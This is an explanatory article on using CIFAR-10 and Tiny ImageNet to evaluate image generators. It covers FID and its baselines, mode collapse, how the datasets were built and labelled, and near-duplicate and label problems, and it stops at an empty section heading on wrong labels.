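# CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as benchmarks for image generators

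## How image generators are judged on small datasets

CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are small datasets of labelled colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes of animals and vehicles. Tiny ImageNet has 120,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes, all taken from ImageNet, the 1,000-class photograph dataset of the 2012 ILSVRC competition. Researchers use both to test classifiers, which name what a picture shows, and to train and score image generators, which make new pictures. What can be learned about a generator from such a score depends a good deal on the number of classes, the number of images and the resolution.

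A generative model, or generator, produces new images that resemble its training images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the photographs in a dataset as random draws from an unknown probability distribution over all possible images. Training adjusts a neural network until its own distribution is close to the unknown one. The trained network generates an image by drawing from its distribution, and each image drawn is called a sample.

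An unconditional generator samples from the whole distribution, so a user can't choose whether a CIFAR-10 model returns a frog or a truck. A class-conditional generator takes a class label as input and samples from that class. *Volterra Generative Models via Markovian Lifting* (2026) describes a class-conditional generator for CIFAR-10, scored on equal numbers of samples from each class. An unconditional generator has to reproduce the class proportions without labels to set them.

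A classifier's accuracy is the share of test photographs whose labels it predicts correctly. A generator's samples have no single correct answer to match, since a huge number of different frog pictures would be acceptable and none of them has to be in the dataset. Counting how many samples a classifier labels as frogs would not measure variety, so a generator that returned the same clear frog picture ten thousand times would get a perfect score.

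The Inception Score (IS), an early measure, rewards samples for confident class predictions and for a wide spread of classes across the whole set. Lamb (2021) objects in *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* that a generator could beat real photographs on IS by repeating one clean picture per class. A generator that copied its training images would also score high. Some kinds of generator can compute a probability for any photograph, so they can be scored by the average over photographs kept out of training. Other kinds define no such probability, and according to Lamb, this is why researchers looked for measures that need only the images.

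### Two ways to fail

Image generators are judged on fidelity, which is how far their samples look like real photographs, and diversity, which is how much of the variety in the real photographs they reproduce. If a generator trained on CIFAR-10 produces sharp, convincing pictures but only of ships, frogs and trucks, its fidelity is high and its diversity is poor, because seven classes never appear. This is usually called mode collapse. The term also covers the milder case in which every class appears but all the horses stand in the same pose. A generator that produces all ten classes in the right proportions, but with every picture blurred, keeps most of the diversity and loses fidelity.

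*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with points on a plane. One model generates points near every real point, but also many that are far from any real point. Another generates only points close to real ones, but leaves many real points with no generated point nearby. A symmetric score, which stays the same when the real and generated sets are swapped, ranks both models below a good one but doesn't show which fault each has.

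An image generator can lose both fidelity and variety at once. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) compares models that must turn random noise into a CIFAR-10 image in a single step. A standard flow-matching model collapses to the mean image, which is neither realistic nor varied. A variant of that model produces blurry shapes, which is more clearly a loss of fidelity.

### Comparing two sets of images

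There is no single correct image to check a sample against, so researchers compare a set of samples with a reference set of real photographs. Comparing raw pixels would work poorly, because shifting a photograph of a cat two pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values even though the picture looks practically the same.

A feature network, which is a neural network already trained on other images, avoids this problem by turning each picture into a list of numbers that depend more on shapes, textures and objects than on exact pixel values. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists. If each list gives the coordinates of a point, the reference set forms one cloud of points and the samples form another, and the generator's score measures how well the two clouds match.

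The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Dufour (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, calls the "de facto arbiter of image generation". It compares features extracted from real and generated images, usually by Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. FID summarises each set of features by its mean and covariance (its centre and spread) and measures the distance between the two summaries. Lower is better. Inception features agree poorly with human judgements of image quality (Vashist et al.), so some researchers compute the same distance with a different network, such as DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels.

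An FID of 4 is hard to interpret without the real-against-real baseline, which is the score of one set of real images against another from the same dataset. Vashist and colleagues measured a version of this baseline on ImageNet by scoring randomly drawn training photographs, as if a perfect generator had made them, against the full training set of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 photographs and 0.85 with 50,000. Because all the photographs were real, the improvement came from the larger sample alone.

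The choice of photographs for the reference set also matters. Researchers keep a held-out set out of training so that they can check whether a generator has learned something general or memorised its training photographs. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) uses two held-out sets to evaluate unconditional diffusion models, because diffusion models overfit on datasets as small as CIFAR-10. The researchers set aside 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, balanced across the classes, as a validation set and trained on the other 45,000. They saved a copy of each model every 50,000 steps, measured the FID of 10,000 samples from each copy against the validation set, and chose the copy with the lowest FID. They then reported the FID of the same samples from that copy against CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs, which had not been used to train the model or choose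 the copy.

Some papers compare generated images with the CIFAR-10 training set, including *Deciding When to Switch* (2026), a study of adversarial networks, and *Volterra Generative Models via Markovian Lifting*. A program that returned all its training images would score perfectly on this comparison. Copying is a plausible concern on small datasets because models can be shown each image many times. Training the Volterra model took 51.2 million image presentations, or about a thousand for each of the 50,000 photographs.

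### The families of generator

Most generators belong to one of a few families, which Lai and colleagues survey:

- Autoregressive models build an image one value at a time, each conditional on the values before it. They give exact probabilities and are slow to draw from.
- Normalizing flows learn an invertible map between random noise and images. This also gives exact probabilities, but invertibility restricts the design of the network.
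- Variational autoencoders (VAEs) pair an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, with a decoder, which rebuilds it. Decoding a random code gives a new image.
- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train two networks against each other: one turns noise into images, and the other classifies images as real or generated.
- Diffusion models add noise to photographs step by step and learn to reverse the process. Flow-matching models learn a velocity that carries noise to images along a continuous path.
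- One-step models produce an image in a single pass, either by imitating a slower diffusion model or by learning the whole jump from noise to image directly.

The training method influences how a model fails. VAEs are known for blurry images, and Lai and colleagues derive the reason. Standard VAE training minimises the squared error between the original image and its reconstruction. The best output for a given code is therefore the average of all the training images that could have led to that code. When two unrelated images share a region of the code space, the decoder returns a blend of the two.

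Training objectives also differ in how strongly they penalise a lack of diversity. Training by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of real images, p, and the generator's distribution, q. This divergence is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over real images x. If q is zero for some kind of image in the data, such as all frogs, the divergence is infinite. An idealised GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite in the same situation and so penalises the missing class less.

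FID can differ widely between families of generators, even on tiny images. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 FIDs of 113.9 for a VAE, 11.0 and 6.7 for two diffusion models, and 9.3 for flow matching, all measured against the full training set. The VAE is clearly the worst, but the order of the other three is weaker evidence about their families, since flow matching beats both diffusion models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

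Diffusion and flow matching now dominate, but they typically run the network several times for each image. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the research into one-step models to the computation this requires. In *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026), a flow-matching model reached an FID of 3.54 on CIFAR-10 with 250 network evaluations per image. The best one-step and two-step models trained to imitate it did worse, scoring 11.21 and 8.28.

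### Why researchers start small

Training classifiers and small generators on small images takes little compute. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), classifiers took from about five hours to train on CIFAR-10 to about four days on a copy of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Each GAN in *Deciding When to Switch* trained on a single GPU, which made it practical to train five independent models and report the spread of their scores.

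Because runs on small datasets take little compute, researchers can also vary a method one part at a time. *Faster Inference of Flow-Based Generative Models via Improved Data-Noise Coupling* (2026) does all its experiments of this kind on unconditional CIFAR-10, changing how the method pairs noise with images, how many sets of noise it stores and how many images it processes at once.

A new CIFAR-10 score can also be compared with years of earlier ones. *Jumping up and down* (2026) presents a diffusion model for discrete data with an FID of 2.07 and lists it with three diffusion models for continuous data: EDM (2022) at 1.97, ScoreSDE (2021) at 2.20 and IDDPM (2021) at 2.90. Anyone who knows the field can quickly see roughly where the new model ranks, but the comparison is not very exact. When the researchers trained EDM themselves, they got 2.09, which puts their own model slightly ahead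 of EDM instead of behind it.

CIFAR-10 is still a standard first test in late 2026. Duong, Auffenberg and Steidl (2026) replace the random motion that underlies diffusion models with one of limited speed in *Finite speed Ornstein-Uhlenbeck-Kac processes and their applications in generative modeling*, posted in November. Most of their paper is mathematics, and CIFAR-10 is the only image dataset in their main experiments, included "as a proof of concept". With 200 steps per image, their model reached an FID of 3.48, against 3.50 for a diffusion baseline and 3.59 for flow matching. With 100 steps, flow matching did better, with 4.01 against their model's 4.12. They call the result competitive, and it supports no stronger claim, because the lead over diffusion at 200 steps is about 0.6 per cent and Dufour, working with ImageNet models, advises treating gaps below about 1.3 per cent as inconclusive.

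Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Dataloops*, tested a method that repairs flawed training images while the generator trains. They blurred or heavily compressed 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 and left the rest unchanged. Training on the clean images alone gave an FID of 8.79, while treating every image as clean gave between 11.26 and 112.43, depending on the damage. One round of their method gave an FID between 4.83 and 5.53. Because they had damaged the images themselves, they could also compare the repaired images with the originals, which is impossible with images that were poor from the start. After these tests, they moved on to text-to-image models trained on tens of millions of images.

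Other projects follow the same order. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) lists three benchmarks "of increasing complexity": CIFAR-10, then the face dataset FFHQ and ImageNet, both at 256 by 256 pixels.

### The order of the work

Anyone scoring a generator on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, or judging a published score, should first check the photographs. Wrong labels can teach a class-conditional generator the wrong images for a class, and near-duplicates (cropped, shifted, recoloured or recompressed copies of another image) can put what is nearly a training photograph into the held-out set. The next step is to examine the FID, including its reference set and number of samples. The number of classes affects how to interpret it, because a generator that omits one class misses a tenth of CIFAR-10 but only one two-hundredth of Tiny ImageNet. The FID also mixes fidelity with diversity,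 so each needs its own measure. The generator should then be tested for copying, which would improve an FID computed against the training set. The last steps are to compare the results with other people's scores and to consider whether a ranking on images this small holds for larger ones.

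## What CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet contain

Both datasets are small selections from much larger collections, and how the images were selected determines what a generator trained on them can learn. The selection process for CIFAR-10 is documented in detail, including the instruction sheet for the labellers. Tiny ImageNet began as a student exercise and has much less documentation.

### Where the CIFAR-10 photographs came from

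The CIFAR-10 photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University assembled over six months and have since withdrawn. Krizhevsky (2009) describes the process in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*. The researchers searched Google, Flickr, Altavista and other search engines for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun. They removed exact duplicates and mostly white images, which tended to be artificial figures, then shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels. This left 80 million colour images under 79,000 search terms, or about a thousand per term.

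Each image's only label was the search term used to find it, and Krizhevsky calls these labels "extremely unreliable". Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton turned a small part of the collection into a dataset with labels that people had checked. They named it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work.

The researchers hired students and paid them by the hour, so the students had no financial reason to rush. Each student looked through the images found under one class name and rejected those that didn't belong. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, but Tiny Images had only about 3,000 per search term, so the students also went through the narrower terms that WordNet lists under each class name. For "ship", these include cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate. The researchers then checked every label themselves.

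CIFAR-10's class labels don't preserve narrower terms such as "frigate" and "ocean liner". Both are labeled as ships, so a generator that never produces a frigate can still match the class proportions exactly.

### The labelling rules

The main test was whether a labeller would be likely to give the class name if asked for a single basic category for the main object. Only one object could be prominent, so labellers had to reject a picture of two equally prominent horses. They also had to reject line drawings and cartoons, but the instruction sheet allowed "fairly photorealistic drawings that have internal texture", so a few CIFAR-10 images may not be photographs. If a class name had two meanings, only the main one counted.

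The rules were more lenient about how the object appeared. Unusual viewpoints were welcome, as were partly hidden objects, provided the labeller might have recognised them without knowing the class in advance. The researchers wanted some cluttered backgrounds but also accepted plain ones. The students were to reject doubtful images because, according to the sheet, wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one.

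These rules affect what counts as a good sample. The labellers were supposed to reject a photograph of a herd of deer, for example, even though such photographs are ordinary. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 that never draws herds is therefore reproducing its data correctly, and their absence isn't evidence of mode collapse. If a generator did draw convincing herds, its samples would move away from the reference set, and the extra variety would not improve a score based on that set.

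The preference for rejecting doubtful pictures should also leave CIFAR-10 with fewer ambiguous objects than an ordinary web search returns. If a generated sample could be either a cat or a dog, the cause is more likely to be the generator than the data. This is only a tendency, because plenty of real CIFAR-10 images are hard to make out. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, cite an error rate of roughly 6 per cent for a trained human classifying CIFAR-10 images. The original labellers had an easier job, since they knew which class they were looking for and only had to accept or reject each image.

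Images within each class vary a lot because the rules allowed odd angles and busy backgrounds. The dataset has no labels for pose or background, so the class labels can't be used to check whether a generator has lost this variation.

According to the sheet, students didn't need to worry much about duplicates, which the researchers planned to remove by computer. They compared images by L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixel values. They set the threshold loosely enough to catch copies re-saved as JPEGs, but near-duplicates still got through.

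### Six animals and four vehicles

Six of the ten classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). According to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's official download page, automobiles include sedans and SUVs, while trucks include only big trucks. Neither class includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 600 images in each of 100 classes. None of the CIFAR-100 classes overlaps with those in CIFAR-10.

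CIFAR-10 excludes pickups, which keeps its automobile and truck classes distinct. A generator that blends the two classes could easily produce something that looks like a pickup. A person would probably accept the picture as a realistic vehicle, although the labelling rules excluded pickups from the training data.

Some CIFAR-10 classes look much more alike than others. Krizhevsky trained an early classifier on the dataset and published its confusion matrix, a table of how often images of each class receive each possible label. The classifier often mistook cats for dogs but rarely mistook animals for vehicles, apart from the occasional bird labelled as a plane. It was weak by later standards, and by 2017 the best error rate that Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite was 3 per cent. But confusing cats with dogs makes sense at this resolution, where the two may differ by only a few pixels around the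 ears and muzzle. A generator that confuses cats with dogs is therefore harder to catch with a classifier than one that confuses cats with trucks.

### The split and the files

The researchers randomly assigned 5,000 images from each of the ten classes to the training set and left 1,000 for the test set, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. An unconditional generator that has learned the training distribution should therefore produce each class about a tenth of the time. The classes are balanced by design, and there is no reason to expect as many frogs as dogs on the web or in Tiny Images.

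The CIFAR-10 download splits the training set into five files of 10,000 images and puts the test set in a sixth. According to Krizhevsky's download page, the test file has exactly 1,000 images per class, but a single training file may have more images of one class than another. Selecting 1,000 training images from each class, instead of using the first file, ensures that a 10,000-image reference set is balanced.

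In the binary version, each image takes 3,073 bytes. The first byte is the label, a number from 0 to 9. The next 1,024 bytes are the red values of the 32 by 32 pixels, row by row from the top, followed by 1,024 green and 1,024 blue values. A complete file is 30,730,000 bytes, so checking its size can reveal a damaged download. A program that reads the bytes in the wrong order produces scrambled pictures, and displaying a few before computing any score helps catch this error.

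A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which are far from independent. Krizhevsky found that neighbouring pixels in Tiny Images were strongly correlated, as were pixels in mirror-image positions. He attributes the symmetry to people taking photographs with the ground level and the main object in the middle. He also removed the 1,000 of the 3,072 directions in which the images varied least, and saw no difference in how they looked. A generator can get much of a small photograph right by learning these regularities, before it has learned anything specific to classes such as frogs or ships.

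### What the labels were for

CIFAR-10 has been connected to generative modelling from the start. Most of Krizhevsky's report is about a generative model, which he trained on about two million unlabelled images from Tiny Images, about 40 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. He then used the labelled images to test whether the model had learned anything useful.

The model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of units for the pixel values and a second layer of hidden units for features. Every pixel is connected to every hidden unit by a weight, and there are no connections within a layer. The weights assign an energy E(v, h) to each combination of an image v and a hidden state h. Combinations with low energy are more probable. For units that are either on or off, the probability of an image is

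p(v) = Σ_h exp(−E(v, h)) / Σ_u Σ_g exp(−E(u, g)).

The numerator sums over all the hidden states that could go with the image v. The denominator sums over all possible pairs of an image u and a hidden state g, which are far too many to compute for a large model. For continuous pixel values, Krizhevsky replaced the sum over images with an integral, which presents the same difficulty.

He therefore couldn't score the model by the probability it gave to photographs kept out of training. Instead he measured its reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image and the model's reconstruction of it from the hidden layer. Krizhevsky calls this "not a very good measure" of how well the model's distribution matches the data, because it depends heavily on how quickly the sampling procedure moves from one image to another.

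Krizhevsky also looked at the filters, the patterns of weights connecting each hidden unit to the pixels. Two other groups had tried to train similar models and got only noisy or uniform filters. His own first attempt, with 8,000 hidden units, gave no better results. He then trained 26 small models, 25 on patches of 8 by 8 pixels and one on whole images shrunk to that size. These learned to detect edges, and he merged them into one large model. Later, he spread the work over several computers and trained a model with 10,000 hidden units directly on 32 by 32 images.

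Krizhevsky used CIFAR-10 for a more practical test of the generative model. He trained classifiers on the raw pixels and on the features the model had learned, then compared their accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The classifiers trained on the learned features were far more accurate. The best result came from a neural network that started with the generative model's weights and was trained further on the labelled images.

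CIFAR-10 was closely connected with generative models from the start, but it was made to test features by classification, and it suits that purpose better than scoring generated images. Its ten thousand test photographs are enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within about a percentage point, but they are a rather small set for FID, given how much the number of images alone changed the score in Vashist and colleagues' baseline.

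### Tiny ImageNet as a course challenge

Tiny ImageNet comes from CS231n, a Stanford course on neural networks for images. Its *Course Project* page offers the dataset as a fallback for students who can't think of a project. Students who chose it had to classify the images as accurately as possible and submit their predictions to a server, which ranked them on a class leaderboard. The spring 2017 project instructions still included the challenge. The usual citation is a 2015 report by Ya Le and Xuan Yang, *Tiny ImageNet Visual Recognition Challenge*. Activeloop's *Visualization of the Tiny ImageNet dataset in the Deep Lake UI* lists them as the dataset's curators.

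All Tiny ImageNet images come from ImageNet. *TinyImageNet and Ensembles*, a copy of one of the course's assignments hosted on notebook.community, lists 200 classes, each with 500 training images, 50 validation images and 50 test images. That makes 100,000 training images and 10,000 in each of the other two sets. The course released labels for the training and validation images but not the test images. The assignment also splits the dataset into two halves of 100 classes, TinyImageNet-100-A and TinyImageNet-100-B, so a "Tiny ImageNet" score on only 100 classes may come from one of these.

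Unlike CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet also has bounding boxes, rectangles marking where the labelled object is. *Tiny ImageNet*, a page in the documentation of the Olympus software library, mentions boxes for both training and validation images. The challenge did not require them, but they could help check whether a generator draws objects at realistic sizes and positions.

One student's results raise doubt about whether Tiny ImageNet's validation and test sets are comparable. In *Tiny ImageNet Challenge*, Boin combined the predictions of 11 networks and got 49.0 per cent of the validation images right, but only 44.0 per cent of the test images. Each set has 10,000 images, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about one and a half percentage points. Boin had used the validation images to tune the networks, which could have inflated the first figure, but found this explanation unconvincing.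 Individually, the 11 networks scored between 45.2 and 46.4 per cent on the validation images, so even the lowest of these scores was higher than the combined predictions' score on the test images.

Boin's other possible explanation is that the two sets of photographs differ statistically. A single student project can't settle this, but if the sets do differ, the same generated samples could get different FIDs against the validation and test images. Computing the FID between the two sets of real images would be a simple check, and it doesn't require the missing labels.

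### The 200 classes

Tiny ImageNet's original class labels are WordNet codes. For example, the first class in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* is n01443537, which a separate Hugging Face file of ImageNet class names lists as goldfish. Copies of the dataset often replace the codes with numbers from 0 to 199. A class-conditional generator needs to be trained and scored with the same numbering. Otherwise, images generated for the goldfish class may be scored against pictures of something else.

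About 60 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes are animals, from jellyfish and cockroaches to lions and African elephants. Vehicles and clothes account for about 15 classes each, and food and drink for slightly more. Five classes are landscapes (alp, cliff, coral reef, lakeside and seashore), and a picture of a lakeside may have no single object to draw. Most of the other classes are tools, household objects, devices, sports equipment, buildings and other structures. This is a much wider range than in CIFAR-10, where every image is supposed to show an animal or a vehicle.

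Some Tiny ImageNet classes are very similar. Golden retrievers and Labrador retrievers are separate classes, as are American lobsters and spiny lobsters, beer bottles and pop bottles, and suspension bridges and steel arch bridges. Tabby, Persian and Egyptian cats each have their own class. These distinctions come from ImageNet, whose official class list, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, has separate entries for Persian and Egyptian cats.

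*Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) used WordNet to group the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and kept only groups of two or three, which left 29. As a rough estimate, then, 58 to 87 classes have one or two close relatives in WordNet. The true number is probably higher because the researchers dropped larger groups. They also warn that WordNet groups words by meaning, so two classes in the same group may not look alike.

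Tiny ImageNet is not a representative sample of ImageNet either. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) counts 130 dog classes among ImageNet's 1,000. A random fifth of the classes would include about 26 of these, but Tiny ImageNet has only six. A generator's results on Tiny ImageNet are therefore weak evidence about how it would handle the many dog breeds in the full dataset. The course pages don't explain how the staff chose the 200 classes.

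### Copies that differ

Because the test labels are missing, researchers often use the validation images as the test set. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* describes Tiny ImageNet as having 550 images per class, with 500 for training and 50 "for testing", and holds back a tenth of the training images for validation. The Olympus library lists 90,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. These add up to 110,000, the number of labelled images, so its test set is probably the original validation set.

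One widely used copy of Tiny ImageNet omits the test images. Its Hugging Face dataset card lists only the 100,000 training and 10,000 validation images, although the summary refers to 50 test images per class. The simulation library fl-sim uses this copy and, according to a comment in *Source code for fl_sim.data_processing.fed_tiny_imagenet*, treats the validation set as the test set "for simplicity".

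This is fine for classifiers, which need labelled test images, but it makes published scores for generators harder to interpret. "FID against the Tiny ImageNet test set" could refer to the official test images or the official validation images. A generator trained on 90,000 images also has only 450 training examples per class, instead of the 500 in the full set of 100,000. The unlabelled test images can be used for an unconditional FID, which doesn't depend on labels, but not for comparing generated images of a particular class, such as goldfish, with real ones.

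A repository record by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Tiny-Imagenet*, describes the dataset as 100,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, rather than 64 by 64. Researchers usually scale and crop ImageNet photographs to that larger size for classifiers, so the record may refer to an enlarged copy. Enlarging the images can't restore the detail lost in shrinking them, and a generator trained on such a copy would learn to produce large, blurred images.

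The files may also carry traces of compression. The example in the Hugging Face card is a 64 by 64 JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. The original download also appears to be compressed, since the course assignment lists the full dataset at about 490 megabytes, while 120,000 uncompressed images at 12,288 bytes each would take almost 1.5 gigabytes. If the compression discarded detail after the photographs were shrunk, the resulting artifacts are part of the training data, and a generator that matches the data well will reproduce them.

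### How the photographs were shrunk

ImageNet photographs vary in size and shape, and they can be made 64 pixels square in different ways. Cropping to a square keeps the proportions but may cut off part of the object. Squeezing the whole photograph into a square keeps everything but distorts the proportions. The descriptions that usually accompany Tiny ImageNet don't document whether the photographs were cropped or how they were resized. The course assignment mentions only that the images "have been downsampled to 64x64 pixels", and neither the Hugging Face cards nor the Olympus page adds any detail.

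This matters to someone who enlarges the reference set by adding more ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, but not to someone who only uses the images as supplied. If the new photographs are cropped or shrunk differently, even a generator that has learned Tiny ImageNet perfectly will seem to have faults, because its samples will differ from the reference images in proportions or sharpness.

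Chrabaszcz and colleagues document their own version of ImageNet much better. They squeezed each photograph into a square, which changed its proportions, and compared six methods of computing the new pixels by training a small classifier on the images from each. Five methods gave very similar error rates. The sixth, nearest-neighbour, did worse at every learning rate they tried. It copies individual pixels without averaging over the ones around them. They used the box method, which takes averages, for the rest of their experiments.

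That result is reassuring for classifiers but doesn't carry over directly to generators, which have to reproduce an image's sharpness as well as its content. A classifier can do equally well on slightly sharper or softer images because the difference has little to do with what they show.

### ImageNet at 64 by 64

ImageNet64x64, the dataset that Chrabaszcz and colleagues made in this way, is easy to confuse with Tiny ImageNet because both consist of ImageNet photographs at the same resolution. But ImageNet64x64 keeps all 1,000 classes and all the images, with 732 to 1,300 training images and 50 validation images per class, and takes up 16 gigabytes. Tiny ImageNet has a fifth of the classes, with 500 training images in each, and less than a tenth as many training images overall.

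Because the classes in ImageNet64x64 are unequal in size, an unconditional model trained on it should generate some classes almost twice as often as others, while one trained on Tiny ImageNet should generate all classes equally often. Published FIDs for "ImageNet 64" and Tiny ImageNet therefore measure performance on different tasks and are not interchangeable.

Van den Oord and colleagues made an older dataset, Downsampled ImageNet, in 2016 for training models without labels. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, it contains all the ImageNet images but none of the class labels. Without the labels, it can't be used to train a class-conditional generator.

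Chrabaszcz and colleagues also made versions at 32 by 32 and 16 by 16 pixels, and trained classifiers of similar design on all three. Their results give some idea of what is lost at each size:

| Version of ImageNet | Images whose class the network got wrong | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 66.6% | 1.0 day |
| 32 by 32 pixels | 45.4% | 4.9 days |
| 64 by 64 pixels | 32.3% | 22 days |

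Each doubling of the width and height made training four to five times slower and the classes considerably easier to recognise. The networks for larger images also had more layers and parameters, so resolution doesn't explain all the improvement. Still, the 64-pixel photographs in Tiny ImageNet probably contain a lot of class information that would be missing at CIFAR-10's resolution.

The loss affects some classes more than others. Chrabaszcz and colleagues measured how often a network classifying 32-pixel images had the correct class among its five best guesses. It did so for 100 per cent of trolleybuses, 70 per cent of projectiles and 26 per cent of plastic bags. Trolleybus and projectile are also classes in Tiny ImageNet. A trolleybus has a distinctive shape that remains recognisable when the image is shrunk, while a projectile can be anything from a bullet to a missile. A generated projectile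 will therefore be harder to judge, for people as well as for networks.

These experiments tested whether researchers could tune a method on small images and then use the settings on large ones. The best range of learning rates stayed much the same across the three resolutions and networks of different widths. This supports using small images to tune classifiers, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained no generators.

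### The two datasets compared

Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 but twenty times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. Its images also have four times as many pixels, each with three colour values.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 200 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 |
| Validation images per class | none | 50 |
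| Test images per class | 1,000 | 50, labels withheld |
| Total images | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Pixels | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 12,288 |

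## Duplicates, wrong labels and the withdrawn source

The faults in the two datasets do not all affect the same measures. Wrong labels, for example, can distort the score for a single class and leave the overall FID almost unchanged.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

Krizhevsky's pixel comparison missed many near-duplicates, so Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, compared features instead. They trained a small classifier on the CIFAR-10 training set, including altered copies of the photographs, so that it would learn to ignore small changes. They then used it as a feature network to find the nearest training image to each of the 10,000 test images. One person inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. The matching pairs fell into three types:

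- Exact duplicates have almost identical pixels throughout.
- Near-duplicates come from the same camera shot, but one copy has different colours, scaling or position.
- Very similar images come from different shots, and the differences are visible only at a second glance.

Barz and Denzler found no exact duplicates in CIFAR-10, and most of the matches were near-duplicates. Counting all types, they found 286 duplicates between the test and training sets and 39 within the test set. Together these make up 3.25 per cent of the test set, the figure people usually cite, but the overlap with the training set alone is 2.9 per cent. Frogs had the most duplicates (59) and cats the fewest (11).

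In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues put the overlap at about 800 test images, or 8 per cent. For each test image, they checked the ten nearest training images by pixel distance and the ten nearest by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, whereas Barz and Denzler checked only one. They also used a looser rule, counting any two images with "the same object in the same pose", even at a different zoom or with different colours, so two photographs of the same parked car taken a minute apart would probably count. Neither team tested how much of the gap comes from the search and how much from the rule, so 3 per cent is best treated as a low estimate and 8 per cent as a generous one.

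Neither count covers duplicates within the training set. Barz and Denzler left these out because they matter little for comparing classifiers. They matter more for generators, which are more likely to memorise an image that appears several times. Krizhevsky split the images at random, so if 2.9 per cent of test images have a match among the 50,000 training images, about the same share of training images should have one there too. That would be roughly 1,400 images, or about 4,000 by Recht and colleagues' rule.

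Duplicates between the training and test sets can't affect an FID computed against the training set, which doesn't use the test images. They should also have little effect on an FID computed against the test set. Because the two sets come from the same random split, a program that returned random training photographs would score about as well as the real-against-real baseline, with or without duplicates. Duplicates are a bigger problem for tests that compare individual images, such as a test of whether samples lie closer to the training photographs than to the test photographs.

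### Replacement test sets for CIFAR-10

Barz and Denzler made a corrected test set, ciFAIR-10, by replacing every duplicate they had found with a new image from 80 Million Tiny Images. They followed the original labelling instructions and compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data. They also published the list of duplicates, so users can delete the affected test images instead. ciFAIR-10 leaves the training set unchanged, including any duplicates within it.

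Six classifiers made more errors on ciFAIR-10 than on the original test set, by 0.41 percentage points on average, but only two of them swapped places in the ranking. A generator's FID should also change little, since about 97 per cent of the images are the same in both sets.

Replacing the whole test set is riskier. Recht and colleagues collected about 2,000 new images from Tiny Images and carefully matched the original selection. They matched even the search terms, because some unexpected ones are common, such as "stealth bomber", the most frequent in the airplane class. Classifiers of two standard designs still fell from about 93 per cent accuracy on the old test set to about 85 per cent on the new one. The researchers estimate that duplicates explain at most one percentage point of the drop, and they attribute the rest to a small, unintended difference between the two sets of photographs.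 A difference like this could also raise a generator's FID even if its images were no worse, and 2,000 images are too few for a reliable FID.

### Duplicates in Tiny ImageNet

Nobody seems to have published a count of duplicates in Tiny ImageNet. The nearest evidence is *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), in which Kisel, Volkov and colleagues searched the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They computed DINOv2 features for every image, found its five nearest neighbours, and checked the pairs that were close enough. Of the 50,000 validation images, 797 had an exact copy in the training set, always under a different label. Another 269 had near-duplicates there, including altered copies and photographs of the same object from a slightly different angle. Within the training set, 5,836 images had exact copies.

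ImageNet's makers apparently removed duplicates only within each class, so the same photograph can appear under two labels. Such a pair is in Tiny ImageNet only if both classes are among its 200 and both copies were selected, so most of these pairs are probably absent. Near-duplicates are more likely to remain because they tend to share a label. Kisel and colleagues give the example of two photographs of the same dam, one in ImageNet's validation set and one in its training set, and Tiny ImageNet has a dam class.

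Anyone using Tiny ImageNet can run the same search on its 120,000 images, which is a small job for one GPU. The search doesn't need labels, so it can include the unlabelled test images. If two identical photographs turn up in different classes, it is best to remove both from any class-by-class comparison, because at least one of the labels is wrong or incomplete.

### Wrong and disputed labels in CIFAR-10

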